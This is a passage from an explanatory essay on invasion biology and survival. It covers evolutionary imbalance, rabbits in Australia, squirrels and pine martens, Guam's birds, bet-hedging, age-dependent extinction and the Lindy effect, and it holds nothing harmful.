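Nobody can measure how intense competition was over millions of years, so Fridley and Sax used a stand-in called phylogenetic diversity. To calculate it, a biologist draws the family tree of a region's species and adds up the lengths of all its branches in years. Three plant species whose lineages separated 100 million years ago give a total of 300 million years. If two of them separated only 2 million years ago, the total falls to 202 million, because those two share most of their history.

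According to Brown University, where Sax works, they used data on plants from 35 regions and compared the plants' success in eastern North America, the Czech Republic and New Zealand, which all have good records. In all three places, a species was more likely to become invasive if its home region had higher phylogenetic diversity, although the size of the effect varied.

They also examined canals, which let animals from two separated bodies of water mix in both directions. If the hypothesis is right, the side with the richer evolutionary history should send more species across than we would expect from its larger number of species alone. Far more species have moved north through the Suez Canal, from the very diverse Red Sea into the Mediterranean, than south. The Erie and Panama canals join waters that are closer in diversity, and movement through them has been more even. Canals make an attractive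 test because people did not choose most of the animals that passed through them. But three canals are a small sample, and only the Suez Canal joined faunas of very unequal diversity.

Trevor Fristoe and colleagues extended the test to nearly all the world's seed plants in *Evolutionary imbalance, climate and human history jointly shape the global biogeography of alien plants* (2023). They found that successful introduced plants tend to come from large, diverse regions, as Fridley and Sax would expect. But the plants people choose to cultivate tend to come from the same kinds of region, so the pattern may partly reflect which plants people have carried around the world.

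Fan, Fristoe and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological similarities and dissimilarities between donor and recipient regions*, examined 11,604 plant species across 650 regions. All had naturalised somewhere, meaning they had established lasting wild populations outside their native range. A species was more likely to naturalise where the native flora was less diverse than the flora it came from. The hypothesis predicts this, but so does an older explanation, which ecologists call biotic resistance. If any newcomer can easily enter a flora with few species, species from rich regions will do well there even if they are no better at competing than other species. It is also hard to tell from global surveys whether a plant failed in a region or was never brought there.

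Sowing experiments can deal with both problems, because researchers know what they sowed and can put many species into the same ground. Brian, van Kleunen and colleagues (2026), in *Plants That Evolved Under High Phylogenetic Diversity Have Higher Invasion Success*, combined three experiments in Central European grassland, with 64 native and 102 non-native species. The experimenters tilled half the plots and left the vegetation in the rest intact. For each species, Brian and colleagues averaged the phylogenetic diversity of its native regions, corrected for their size. They also allowed for differences in climate and in the number of seeds sown.

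Species from more diverse regions were more likely to have survivors at the end of the first growing season. They did equally well in tilled and intact plots, whereas species from less diverse regions had more survivors in tilled plots than in intact ones. In the one experiment with detailed records of the resident plants, sown species were more likely to establish and survive the first year if they came from more diverse regions than the residents did. The results were similar for native and non-native species, which suggests that the benefit came from where a plant had evolved rather than from being non-native.

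But this benefit was hard to detect after the first year. In the second year, the diversity of a species' home regions had no apparent effect on how many of its plants survived. In the experiment with detailed records, only sown species from more diverse regions than the residents lasted through the second year in intact plots, but very few plants were left by then. The estimated likelihood of flowering rose by a factor of 2.7 for each unit of relative diversity, but with so few plants, the result was not statistically significant.

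Brian and colleagues also found no evidence that the newcomers displaced the residents or lowered their fitness, which they say is necessary to show competitive superiority. They had little chance of finding any, because researchers had surveyed the resident vegetation in only one of the three experiments, and only once. The experiments support the claim that species from richer regions establish more easily under comparable conditions, but longer experiments are needed to show whether those species go on to outcompete the residents.

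### Other reasons why newcomers win

Competitive ability is one of many proposed explanations for invasions. *A conceptual map of invasion biology* (Enders, Havemann and colleagues, 2020) defines 39 hypotheses about why invasions succeed or fail. Researchers rarely test them against one another. *Biological invasions* (Lowry, Rollinson and colleagues, 2013) reviewed more than 1,500 papers and found that superior competitive ability was among the three explanations examined most often, but that most papers considered only one hypothesis. A study that considers only competitive ability can show that an invader grows faster than its neighbours without showing whether that growth explains the invasion.

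One rival explanation is enemy release, the idea that an introduced species thrives because it has left its predators, parasites and diseases behind. Suppose a native plant and a newcomer would each leave 10 offspring if nothing ate them, but local insects reduce the native's offspring by 4 and ignore the newcomer. The newcomer then leaves 10 offspring to the native's 6. It is fitter there, but only because the insects eat its rival. Its lead would disappear if insects from its original range arrived and did as much damage to it, or if someone killed the insects that eat the native.

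Disturbance can also favour newcomers. Ploughing, grazing and building remove established plants, leaving bare soil where new arrivals face little competition for light and water. Fan and colleagues found that plants naturalised more readily in regions that people had modified more heavily than the plants' native ranges. A species that spreads over ploughed land may simply be good at arriving early. The sowing experiments suggest that this applies mainly to species from less diverse regions, since species from more diverse regions did as well in intact grassland as in disturbed grassland.

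Propagule pressure is ecologists' term for how many individuals of a species people release and how often. Repeated releases alone can make a poor colonist look like a good one. If each release of a species has a 2 per cent chance of starting a lasting population, a hundred independent releases have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A species with twice the chance per release, but only five releases, has an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.96⁵). A list of naturalised species would therefore probably include the first species and omit the second, even though the second is the better colonist.

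*The global loss of floristic uniqueness*, an analysis of 658 regions, reports that introduced plants have made floras more alike where two regions share a current or past administration, most likely because such regions trade more. Britain and New Zealand, the two places in Darwin's test, had close colonial ties. We could read the imbalance between them as a difference in competitive ability only if there had been similar numbers of releases in each direction.

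### Evolution after arrival

An invader may also become a better competitor after it arrives. In 1995 the ecologists Bernd Blossey and Rolf Nötzold proposed that a plant free of its old enemies gains little from defending itself against them. Individuals that put less into defence and more into growth would then leave more offspring, and over generations the introduced population would become more competitive than the one it came from. Biologists call this the evolution of increased competitive ability. If this is common, invaders often owe part of their superiority to evolution after they arrived.

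Felker-Quinn, Schweitzer and Bailey (2013), in *Meta-analysis reveals evolution in invasive plant species*, combined 27 studies that grew plants of the same species from native and introduced ranges side by side. Plants from the introduced range grew larger when they had no competitors. But they did not reproduce more, were no less well defended, and showed no general advantage when they had to compete. This last result rests on only five studies, so Felker-Quinn and colleagues advise caution.

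A far larger experiment on a single species suggests the opposite. Canadian horseweed is an annual plant from North and Central America that reached Europe in the seventeenth century and now grows across much of the world. For *Rapid and repeated evolution of increased competitive ability in a global invader* (2026), Nagy, Callaway and colleagues collected it from 100 native populations and 165 introduced ones in Eurasia and Africa. They grew the plants in 5,048 glasshouse pots, either alone, with four other horseweeds from the same population, or with four plants of other species. Half the treatments were well watered, and the rest received a quarter as much water. They scored each population's competitive ability by dividing its growth rate by a measure of how much neighbours held it back.

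Introduced populations scored 19.2 per cent higher than native ones, and they scored higher in both wet and dry pots. This difference could be due to chance if a strongly competitive strain happened to found most of the introduced populations. To check, Nagy and colleagues sorted the populations into four groups by genetic relatedness. In two groups, the introduced populations outscored their native relatives, by 37.1 and 34.2 per cent. A third group showed no clear difference, and the fourth had no native populations. The increase therefore seems to have evolved at least twice.

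The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Felker-Quinn and colleagues asked whether introduced plants in general become better competitors, and found that the answer varied between species. An average near zero is compatible with one species becoming a better competitor, especially when the average comes from so few studies. The studies also measured competition differently. The introduced horseweeds had an advantage only against other species, and the meta-analysis could hide such an advantage because it combined trials against other species with trials against the plant's own.

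Both studies also cast doubt on Blossey and Nötzold's explanation. The meta-analysis found no general loss of defences, and Nagy and colleagues cite earlier work in which introduced horseweeds were larger but no less well defended. Researchers still disagree about how common such gains are. Nagy and colleagues think they may be widespread among invaders, and the older data neither support nor rule out that view.

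The horseweed result is good evidence of competitive superiority, since all the plants had the same soil, water and neighbours, and the advantage held in two very different watering regimes. But the neighbours were ribwort plantain, white clover, prickly lettuce and a brome grass, all native to Eurasia, where many of the introduced horseweeds had been living for centuries. Some of their advantage may therefore come from being adapted to those particular species. The experiment doesn't show how they would do against only North American plants, and it lasted just twelve weeks in a greenhouse.

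It also helps explain why a better competitor need not eliminate its rivals. Tilman told The New York Times (2014) that predators and diseases can wipe out native species, but invading competitors rarely do, and the most common outcome is coexistence. In the glasshouse, horseweeds suffered more from other horseweeds than from different species. If the same is true in a field, a spreading population will increasingly limit its own growth, which can leave room for species that would lose to it one against one.

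### Natives need not be the best

Defenders of native species sometimes infer superiority from survival too. They say that natives must be the species best suited to a place because they have lived there for thousands of years. Gould attacked this reasoning in a 1998 essay on the concept of native plants, arguing that natural selection is a "better than" principle and does not find the optimum. A variant spreads if it does better than the alternatives that are present, even if a plant from across an ocean might do better still.

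Suppose three types of plant reach a valley where they would leave 5, 6 and 7 offspring. The third type takes over. A fourth type, which would leave 9, grows on another continent and has never reached the valley. Even if the third type holds the valley for a million years, we can conclude only that nothing better arrived. Gould pointed out that if natives were optimal, introduced species could not displace them so often, and his examples included Australian marsupials that were displaced by placental mammals. He concluded that many natives are just the organisms that arrived first and did well enough.

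The argument removes one reason for thinking incumbents superior. On this argument, some newcomers are better adapted to a place than the species that evolved there, which is an important concession to anyone who believes in superior survivors. But the newcomer's victory has the same limit as evidence. If the fourth plant reaches the valley and wins, we learn that 9 is more than 7, but there may be a fifth plant that would leave 11.

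Invaders are also an unusual sample of newcomers. One rule of thumb in Enders and colleagues' list is that only about 10 per cent of species get through each step of an invasion. If so, of a hundred species that reach the wild in a new country, about ten will establish themselves and one will become invasive. Many of the others fail because the climate is wrong, so not all of these failures are due to competition from native species. But judging foreign species in general by invaders like the barberry and the horseweed would still make them seem much better competitors than they are.

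That leaves competitive superiority, and Fridley and Sax do use the word "superior" in their paper. Zimmer defended the word after a reader complained that "biologically superior" sounded like the 1930s. A superior species in this sense, he wrote, "simply produced more offspring under identical conditions than another species." It need not be an ideal type.

This ranking is real but depends on the environment. Even the evolutionary imbalance hypothesis, as Brian and colleagues explain it, predicts that a species will be superior only in the kind of environment where it evolved. In Fan and colleagues' model, similarity of temperature alone accounted for 56 per cent of the explained variation, and rainfall for almost 14 per cent more. Darwin allowed for differences in climate in his Eocene contest by requiring a similar climate and letting living competitors come from any part of the world.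 He needed both provisions because palms grew in southern England during the Eocene, and most of the plants that grow there now would do badly in the heat that suited those palms.

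## Why does the same species fail in one place and thrive in another?

Climate can explain why palms grow wild in one country and not in another. A virus, a predator or local people can also make a species thrive in one place and fail in another. All three have shaped the history of the European rabbit.

### The European rabbit

For most of its existence, the European rabbit lived only in the Iberian Peninsula and southern France, where much of the ecosystem depends on it. Since the 1950s, two viral diseases, hunting and habitat loss have sharply reduced its numbers in Iberia. By 2008 there were only 84 to 143 adult Iberian lynxes left, partly because rabbits, their main prey, had become scarce. The rabbit is now endangered in Europe, according to the University of Vienna's *Conservation paradox*, while Australia has far more rabbits than Europe. The endangered listing reflects how fast the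 species has declined, and rabbits are still common enough in parts of Spain to damage crops.

British settlers landed the first rabbits in mainland Australia, five domestic ones, at Sydney in 1788. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) cites records of more than 90 importations before 1859. At least 30 per cent of these led to releases into the wild, but the rabbits died out or stayed near their release sites. Then Thomas Austin, a settler who wanted rabbits to hunt, asked his family in Somerset to send some. A relative recalled that the family could find only six wild rabbits, so they added seven that villagers had kept in hutches. Twenty-four rabbits landed at Melbourne on Christmas Day 1859, so they had probably bred before or during the 80-day voyage.

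Within three years Austin's estate had thousands of rabbits, and in 1865 he reported killing 20,000. Rabbits then spread at about 100 kilometres a year. In 50 years they covered an area 13 times their native range in Iberia, the fastest colonisation on record for an introduced mammal.

Alves and colleagues think this release succeeded after so many had failed because its rabbits had wild ancestry. Australia had also changed, as farmers had created large areas of pasture and killed many of the rabbits' predators. But if that were the whole explanation, they argue, several of the older local populations should have spread too. They compared the genes of 62 rabbits from across the mainland and found that 57 belonged to a single closely related group, whose nearest British relatives live in south-west England, where Austin's family had caught theirs. Many of the earlier rabbits were tame, and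 some had floppy ears or fancy coats. Tameness is useful in a hutch, where people decide which rabbits breed, but dangerous in open country with foxes or eagles.

But wild ancestry was not enough. Alves and colleagues also found one rabbit near Sydney that came from a separate British introduction and had more wild ancestry than Austin's rabbits, but its relatives had not spread. They suggest that Austin's rabbits may already have occupied the surrounding land. In New Zealand, the landscape also affected how quickly rabbits spread. *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand* describes how wild rabbits released in the late 1850s followed sheep grazing across the dry South Island and had occupied all the suitable open country by 1900. The North Island was wetter and mostly forested, so farmers took longer to turn it into pasture, and rabbits did not reach most of the suitable habitat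 there until 1948.

### The virus that reversed the invasion

In 1950 Australian scientists deliberately changed the rabbits' environment by releasing myxoma virus, which usually causes only mild disease in its natural hosts, South American relatives of the European rabbit. Scientists had known since 1896 that it was dangerous to European rabbits, when it killed imported laboratory animals in Montevideo. The first field releases in Australia had failed, and *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* notes that they took place in very dry country without mosquitoes, which spread the virus. Later trials were held in wetter places, and from December 1950 the virus spread out of the Murray Valley across much of south-eastern Australia. It reduced rabbit numbers by more than 90 per cent, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*.

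The rabbits that died were as good at digging, breeding and eating grass as they had been a year earlier. Those abilities had made the species a pest across the continent, but they did not protect it from a virus its ancestors had never been exposed to.

By 1952 the virologist Frank Fenner had found that most of the new strains of the virus were milder than the original, and that the rabbits were evolving resistance. Either change would let more rabbits survive, so survival rates in the field could not show which was responsible. Researchers caught young rabbits and infected them with one standard strain. The proportion that died fell with each annual outbreak, so the rabbits themselves had changed. Before 1950, a gene that helped a rabbit survive myxomatosis would have been useless in Australia, and a rabbit without it might have been fitter. Rabbits remain a serious pest. *The impact of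 integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release* estimates that they cost Australian farming more than 200 million Australian dollars a year and reports that they affect 322 threatened species.

The rabbit is thriving as a pest in Australia but is endangered in Europe. Myxoma virus can't fully explain the difference, because it reached Europe too, after a French doctor released it on his estate in 1952. Iberian rabbits also face hunting, habitat loss and many native predators, though it is hard to say how much each contributes to their decline.

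### Squirrels and martens

Comparing rabbits in Spain with rabbits in Australia shows how one species does in two places, but not whether it is better than a rival. We can compare red and grey squirrels as rivals because they live in the same woods.

Grey squirrels displace red squirrels by competing with them for food and by carrying squirrelpox, a virus that usually kills reds but causes no symptoms in greys. Sheehy, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) explain in *The enemy of my enemy is my friend* that greys replace reds much faster where the virus is present. For most of the twentieth century, anyone comparing the two species in Britain would have concluded that the grey was the better competitor.

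But the greys spread while a native predator, the pine marten, was largely missing. The pine marten is a tree-climbing relative of the weasel that weighs one or two kilograms and eats both kinds of squirrel. It was once common throughout Britain and Ireland. *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape-scale biological control* reports that after long persecution it survived mainly in the west of Ireland and the north of the Scottish Highlands. It has been returning in recent decades.

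In 2016, Sheehy and colleagues studied the effects of the pine marten's return in Scotland. They chose three regions where martens had been back for different lengths of time, which were more than 45 years in the Highlands, 8 to 14 years in central Scotland, and less than five years in the Borders. The Highlands had no grey squirrels. The researchers fixed 223 feeders to trees, each with a lid that an animal had to lift with its head. Glue under the lid caught hairs, which showed which species had visited. They identified 42 individual martens from DNA in the hairs and used the pattern of their visits to estimate how heavily martens used each part of the landscape.

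Sites more exposed to martens were less likely to have greys and more likely to have reds. In the Borders, one more unit on the study's scale of exposure would reduce a 50 per cent chance of finding greys to about 28 per cent. The effect on greys appeared stronger in central Scotland. For reds, the same increase in exposure would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 69 per cent. The study's model predicted almost no greys in the places that martens used most.

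Red squirrels visited feeders less often where martens were common, as we would expect from an animal that recognises the danger, while grey squirrels visited them more often. In Ireland, earlier research found greys in 15.6 per cent of marten droppings and reds in 2.5 per cent. Reds and martens have lived together for thousands of years, and Sheehy and colleagues suspect that greys have not evolved a suitable response to this predator.

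The survey is correlational, since nobody controlled which woods had martens. It also recorded whether squirrels were present, but not how many young they raised. Still, the pattern held within regions as well as between them, and greys did not simply avoid the kind of wood that martens like. People were also culling greys in both regions that had them, but they removed few compared with the number such woods can hold.

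Whether pine martens help red squirrels depends on the habitat. *Habitat mediates coevolved but not novel species interactions* reports that martens suppressed grey squirrels in every habitat it examined, but that reds did better alongside martens only in some, most of all in native broadleaf woods. In plantations of non-native conifers, reds were less likely to occur where martens were present. The paper still concludes that, overall, reds gain far more from losing greys as competitors than they lose to martens.

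If we leave martens out of the contest between the two squirrels because they are outsiders, we should also leave out squirrelpox, an outsider that helps the greys. Greys would probably still win in many woods, though more slowly. This would be real competitive superiority, but in woods where people had killed off the martens.

### The birds of Guam

The return of a predator changed which squirrel species won. On Guam, an island in the western Pacific, a new predator wiped out nearly all the forest birds.

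The brown tree snake is native to Australia, New Guinea and nearby islands. It reached Guam by accident around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo. *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response* estimates that the population began with ten snakes or fewer, possibly a single pregnant female. By the 1980s it had spread across the island and reached densities of more than 50 snakes per hectare, according to *Behavioral differences following ingestion of large meals*. The snake climbs well and hunts at night, when most birds are asleep. The birds it eliminated from the island include the Guam kingfisher, the Guam rail, the Mariana crow and the Guam flycatcher, which is now extinct.

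These birds had survived on Guam for thousands of years, through typhoons, droughts and the arrival of people. But no snake on the island had hunted them in the trees at night, so selection would not have favoured birds that nested out of a snake's reach or stayed alert to one. These habits may have harmed the birds if they took time or kept them from good nest sites. An ornithologist in 1940 would have had little reason to call the birds poorly adapted.

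Saipan, Tinian and Rota show what might have happened on Guam without the snake. *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption* notes that these three islands are within 120 miles of Guam and have similar temperatures and rainfall. The snake did not invade them, and they still have forest birds. *Seed dispersal as an ecosystem service* lists birds, such as the Mariana fruit dove and the bridled white-eye, that disappeared from Guam but survive nearby. Even on Guam, a small population of Micronesian starlings survives on an air force base where people trap the snakes.

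The islands differ in other ways, and several birds on Rota have declined recently without a snake invasion, so snakes can't be the only threat to birds in the region. But given what happened on neighbouring islands and the starling's survival where people trap snakes, it is hard to attribute Guam's losses mainly to anything but snakes. Introduced birds have replaced lost species in Hawaii and New Zealand but not on Guam, which suggests that Guam's birds did not disappear because better birds outcompeted them.

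### Threatened at home, thriving abroad

Other species besides the rabbit are declining in their native ranges and flourishing elsewhere. In *Saving two birds with one stone*, Gibson and Yong (2017) took land vertebrates living wild outside their native ranges from recent compilations and checked each species against the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's register of extinction risk. They added examples of plants and invertebrates. The University of Hong Kong's *HKU biologist reveals important role cities play in conservation of threatened species* (2017) gives their total as 49 globally threatened species with established populations elsewhere.

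The banteng is a wild ox from Southeast Asia. People brought 20 to northern Australia in 1849, and their descendants number nearly 10,000, more than remain in the whole native range. Trappers have caused the population of the Javan myna, a starling popular as a cage bird, to collapse on Java, but more than 100,000 live in Singapore, where captive birds escaped or their owners released them. The Burmese python is declining in Southeast Asia because people take it for its skin, for medicine and as a pet, but in Florida it has caused populations of native mammals to crash.

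Trapping for the pet trade has reduced the yellow-crested cockatoo population in its native Indonesia and East Timor from tens of thousands to an estimated 1,500 to 7,000. About 200 live in Hong Kong. The University of Hong Kong puts this at 10 per cent of the world total, which is about right if the lowest estimate for the native range is correct. If the highest is correct, the share is closer to 3 per cent.

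In most of these cases, people decided the outcome in both places. Hunters introduced many of the large mammals to shoot, and hunting is now the main threat to most of the same species in their native ranges. People took the cockatoo to Hong Kong for its looks and trapped it in Indonesia for the same reason. Whether people in a place feed, ignore or catch an animal can matter more to its survival there than the climate or its rivals.

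In *Threatened Mammals With Alien Populations* (2024), Lisa Tedeschi and colleagues found that 36 of 230 mammal species with established introduced populations, about 16 per cent, were threatened in their native ranges. One of these species is the crested macaque, a monkey whose numbers on its home island of Sulawesi have fallen by 85 per cent since 1978, while populations on other Indonesian islands are stable. If the Red List counted introduced populations, 22 per cent of the 36 species would move to a lower risk category.

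*Many pasts, many futures* (Lundgren, Svenning and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher figure of 22 per cent for introduced mammals. It also reports that 27 per cent of introduced plants are threatened in at least part of their native range, and that half of introduced animals weighing over 100 kilograms are threatened or extinct in their native range. The dromedary camel is an extreme case because its only wild population lives in Australia.

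These figures are high enough to show that a species' success abroad is poor evidence that it is safe at home. They do not show that introduced species are unusually likely to be threatened, since about a quarter of all mammal species are. They also do not show that threatened species would usually do well if people moved them, because Gibson and Yong listed only species that had survived abroad and left out those whose introduced populations had later died out.

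### How often introductions fail

Most introduced populations die out within a few generations, according to *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*. It gives establishment rates of about 10 per cent for invasive weeds and up to 30 per cent for conservation releases and biological control (releasing one organism to control another). Conservation releases usually fail even though the people who run them choose suitable places.

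The "tens rule", a rule of thumb that 10 per cent of species succeed at each step of an invasion, began as a rough summary of introductions to Britain, and its originators allowed for exceptions. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* notes that they put the establishment rate at 61 per cent for organisms released to control weeds, which is high partly because people release them in large numbers.

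Birds also do better than the rule predicts. *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds*, a study of 95 exotic species in Taiwan, reports rates which imply that about 36 species, or 38 per cent, had established themselves. So 10 per cent is not a general law, though it may be a reasonable guess for some plants. Researchers still discuss the rule as a hypothesis, and a 2024 review, *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science*, lists it as one of only two that directly address what makes an introduction succeed.

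Part of the disagreement may be about what to count. The rabbit in Australia is one success out of one if we count species, but only one of more than 90 importations led to the invasion, although some of the others founded small local populations. Failures are also easy to miss, because nobody may notice a few escaped birds that die in their first winter. *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa* warns that unnoticed failures can bias research on invasions. About 80 per cent of attempts failed in its own data, which cover native species colonising new patches of habitat. If many failed introductions go unrecorded, the true success rates are lower than the published ones.

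The study from Taiwan also contains some evidence that certain species are better across the board. Of the 39 species that had already invaded at least two countries, 59 per cent established themselves in Taiwan, compared with 23 per cent of the other 56. If success depended only on a chance match between a species and a place, we would expect a smaller difference. Some of these birds may be generally robust, for instance because they can eat many foods or nest in towns.

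However, a popular cage bird is likely to escape often in every country that imports it, so a species' record of past invasions may partly reflect how many chances it has had. The same doubt applies to the rabbit. It now lives on several continents and hundreds of islands, which is better evidence of robustness than its success in Australia alone. But sailors and settlers spread rabbits deliberately, and feral domestic rabbits do best mostly on islands with few predators or competitors.

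## Does surviving many changes prove more than surviving one?

The rabbit has done well in many places over a few centuries, but some lineages have survived far more change. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 400 million years, through ice ages, the movement of continents, and the asteroid impact 66 million years ago that killed every dinosaur except the birds. Someone who believes that survivors are superior can accept that one success may reflect a lucky fit to one set of conditions. But general robustness seems to explain a lineage's survival through dozens of different conditions better than luck does.

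Surviving many changes is, up to a point, better evidence of robustness than surviving one. Suppose half of all lineages are robust, with a 90 per cent chance of surviving any major change, and half are fragile, with a 50 per cent chance. Then 64 per cent of the lineages that survive one change are robust (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5)), as are 95 per cent of those that survive five.

However, surviving many changes is evidence of general robustness only if the changes test different abilities. Five ice ages mostly test tolerance of cold, and a lineage that survived all five might die out in the first long drought. The calculation also assumes that robust lineages exist. If every lineage had a 50 per cent chance of surviving each change, about one in a thousand would still survive ten. Among many thousands of lineages, several would do so with no special ability.

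### Good years and bad years

In the simplest changing environment, good and bad years alternate. Two hypothetical annual plants grow there, again called A and B but different from those in the gardener's meadow. Type A multiplies by 2.0 in a good year and by 0.4 in a bad one, while type B multiplies by 1.2 and 1.0 respectively.

If good and bad years are equally common, type B outgrows type A in the long run, even though A's average multiplier is higher (1.2 against B's 1.1). This is because each year's multiplier applies to the population left by the year before. After one good year and one bad year, 100 plants of type A have become 80 (100 × 2.0 × 0.4), while 100 plants of type B have become 120. After ten good and ten bad years, in any order, there are about 11 plants of type A and 619 of type B.

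The right average is therefore the geometric mean, which biologists call geometric mean fitness for a type's growth over generations. If a share p of years are good, it equals the good-year multiplier to the power p, times the bad-year multiplier to the power 1 − p. If good and bad years are equally common, A's geometric mean fitness is √(2.0 × 0.4), or about 0.89, so A shrinks by about 11 per cent a year in the long run.

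| Share of good years | A's growth per year | B's growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| 64% | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 90% | 1.70 | 1.18 |

B survives change better than A when fewer than about 64 per cent of years are good, and A does better when more are. As with the meadow and the mountain, we can call either plant robust only for a stated mix of environments.

Even knowing the mix of environments does not settle which type is more likely to survive. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that began with 100 individuals and counted how many lasted 100 generations. In one set of simulations, they kept the geometric mean growth rate at 0.95, so every population was shrinking in the long run, and varied how much growth fluctuated. Populations with larger fluctuations were more likely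 to survive to the end because they could have a lucky run of good years. Okabe and colleagues conclude that the best strategy for survival probably depends on the time span considered.

### The price of hedging

Organisms can adapt to uncertainty itself. *Adaptive noise* defines bet-hedging as a strategy that lowers a type's ordinary average fitness but raises its geometric mean fitness. The biologist Dan Cohen applied this reasoning in the 1960s to plants whose seeds sprout in different years.

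Suppose a seed that sprouts leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while a dormant seed survives both. If good and bad years are equally common and all the seeds sprout at once, each seed leaves two on average, but the first bad year kills them all. If half of them stay dormant, each seed leaves 2.5 on average in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one. The average across years falls to 1.5, but the geometric mean is about 1.12, so the population grows.

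Hedging can even make a poor habitat useful. In an example that Okabe and colleagues re-examine, offspring in a rich habitat multiply by 1.2 in two years out of three and by 0.7 in the third. In a safe but poor habitat they multiply by 0.98 every year, so a population living only there would slowly die out. Yet a parent's line grows fastest if the parent sends about 85 per cent of its offspring to the rich habitat and the rest to the poor one, although the gain over sending them all to the rich habitat is small.

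But hedgers do worse in ordinary times. *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable* describes them as competitively inferior under moderate conditions. If A and B start in equal numbers and nine good years follow, B will make up only about 1 per cent of the plants. A botanist who arrived then would probably conclude that A was displacing an inferior rival. In a small valley, B might die out before a bad year revealed its advantage.

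Like the trade-offs in the laboratory bacteria, this disadvantage is not inevitable. A type that multiplied by 2.1 in good years and 1.1 in bad ones would outgrow both A and B in any mix of good and bad years.

### Are older lineages safer?

If repeated survival shows robustness, old lineages should be less likely to go extinct than young ones. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen tested this with fossils and found that, within a group living in similar ecological conditions, the risk of extinction hardly depended on a lineage's age.

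He used survivorship curves, which *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* explains in terms of individual animals. The curve plots the share of animals still alive at each age, with the share on a logarithmic scale. If the risk of death is the same at every age, the curve is a straight line. A group of genera (sets of closely related species) would also give a straight line if it lost half its members every 10 million years, leaving 50 per cent, then 25, then 12.5. If old genera were safer, the line would become less steep with age.

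Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis to explain the result. A species has to keep adapting just to hold its position, because its rivals, predators and parasites keep evolving too. A long history of adapting therefore gives it no lasting protection from extinction.

Later tests have given mixed results, but a large recent one supports the view that survivors are superior more than Van Valen's work did. In *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) used a catalogue of marine animals to compare old and young genera at 84 boundaries between geological intervals, and found that older genera were generally more likely to survive. Other researchers had found that this advantage remains after allowing for how widespread a genus is and how many species it contains.

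Tikhonov and colleagues asked whether genera become tougher with age or whether the weak ones simply die out first. In their model, each genus receives a fixed toughness when it originates. At each boundary, the model removes as many genera as disappeared in the fossil record, starting with the least tough. This gave older genera too large an advantage, since some old genera do die out in mild extinctions. The team then multiplied each genus's toughness by a random luck factor at each boundary, and the revised model explained about 64 per cent of the variation in survival between groups of different ages. Letting toughness grow or decline steadily over a genus's lifetime did not meaningfully improve the fit.

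So the survivors of many changes seem to be tougher on average, because extinction has removed more of the less tough genera. But luck also plays a large role in the same model. At the best-fitting setting, 57 per cent of extinctions were of genera whose own toughness was enough for them to survive. Under the model's assumptions about how toughness and luck vary, luck accounts for about 70 per cent of the variation in how new genera fare at a given boundary.

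In the model, "luck" includes more than chance. Surviving a volcanic eruption takes different abilities from surviving an ice age, and a single toughness score can't represent all of them, so some of the mismatch is treated as luck. At two boundaries, about 282 and 245 million years ago, only 12 and 14 per cent of genera disappeared, but an unusually large number of those were very old. Tikhonov and colleagues think surviving these events may have required a different kind of resilience.

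Age has also been a disadvantage in some crises. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* reports no effect of age on insects' extinction risk in stable periods, but a strong effect during the mass extinction around 252 million years ago, when older lineages were more likely to die out. The paper's speculative explanation is that old lineages were adapted to the environments before the crisis. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* reports that older dinosaur species had a higher extinction risk during the last 10 million years before the impact, but not earlier. A 2016 review, *Origins of Biodiversity*, concluded that age can either raise or lower extinction risk, and the later studies have not changed that.

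### The Lindy effect

Some people argue from age alone that whatever has lasted a long time will probably last for a long time to come. This is the Lindy effect, which the writer Nassim Taleb popularized. It is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians talked about how long one another's careers would last.

In a simple mathematical version, the chance of lasting beyond age t falls in proportion to 1/t². The expected remaining life then equals the present age, so we would expect a book that has been in print for 40 years to stay in print for another 40. If the risk of ending is constant instead, the expected remaining life is the same at every age. For a species with a constant extinction risk and an average duration of 4 million years, the expected remaining life is 4 million years whether the species is 1 million or 10 million years old.

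The fossil evidence does not support a general Lindy effect for species. Van Valen's finding implies no such effect, and the crises among insects and dinosaurs show the reverse. Marine genera show a modest effect, which sorting can explain. But a genus can last a long time because it contains many species, even if each lasts no longer than usual, so this result does not directly apply to species.

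Long survival can still be informative even when age gives no protection. If the annual risk of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* applies this to humans and rules out annual background risks above about 1 in 14,500. At that rate, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been roughly one in a million. This puts an upper limit on the risk from hazards that people faced throughout those years, but not on the risk from a hazard that first appeared last century.

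### Protection that stops working

Marine molluscs show how a long record of survival can mislead. In 1986 the palaeontologist David Jablonski compared the kinds of mollusc that survived in ordinary times with those that survived the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. In ordinary times, species lasted longer if their larvae drifted in the plankton (Raup 1995, *The Role of Extinction in Evolution*). Drifting spreads a species over a wide area, so a local disaster is less likely to kill all its members.

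The heath hen, a North American bird, shows how a small range can leave a species vulnerable to local disasters. Raup's popular essay *Extinction* describes how it once lived from Maine to Virginia, but by 1870 hunters had wiped it out everywhere except the island of Martha's Vineyard. After people created a refuge there, its numbers rose to about 2,000 by 1915. Then a fire, a hard winter, an influx of hawks and a poultry disease struck almost together, and the last bird disappeared in the 1930s. An island fire could not have threatened the species when it lived along much of the coast.

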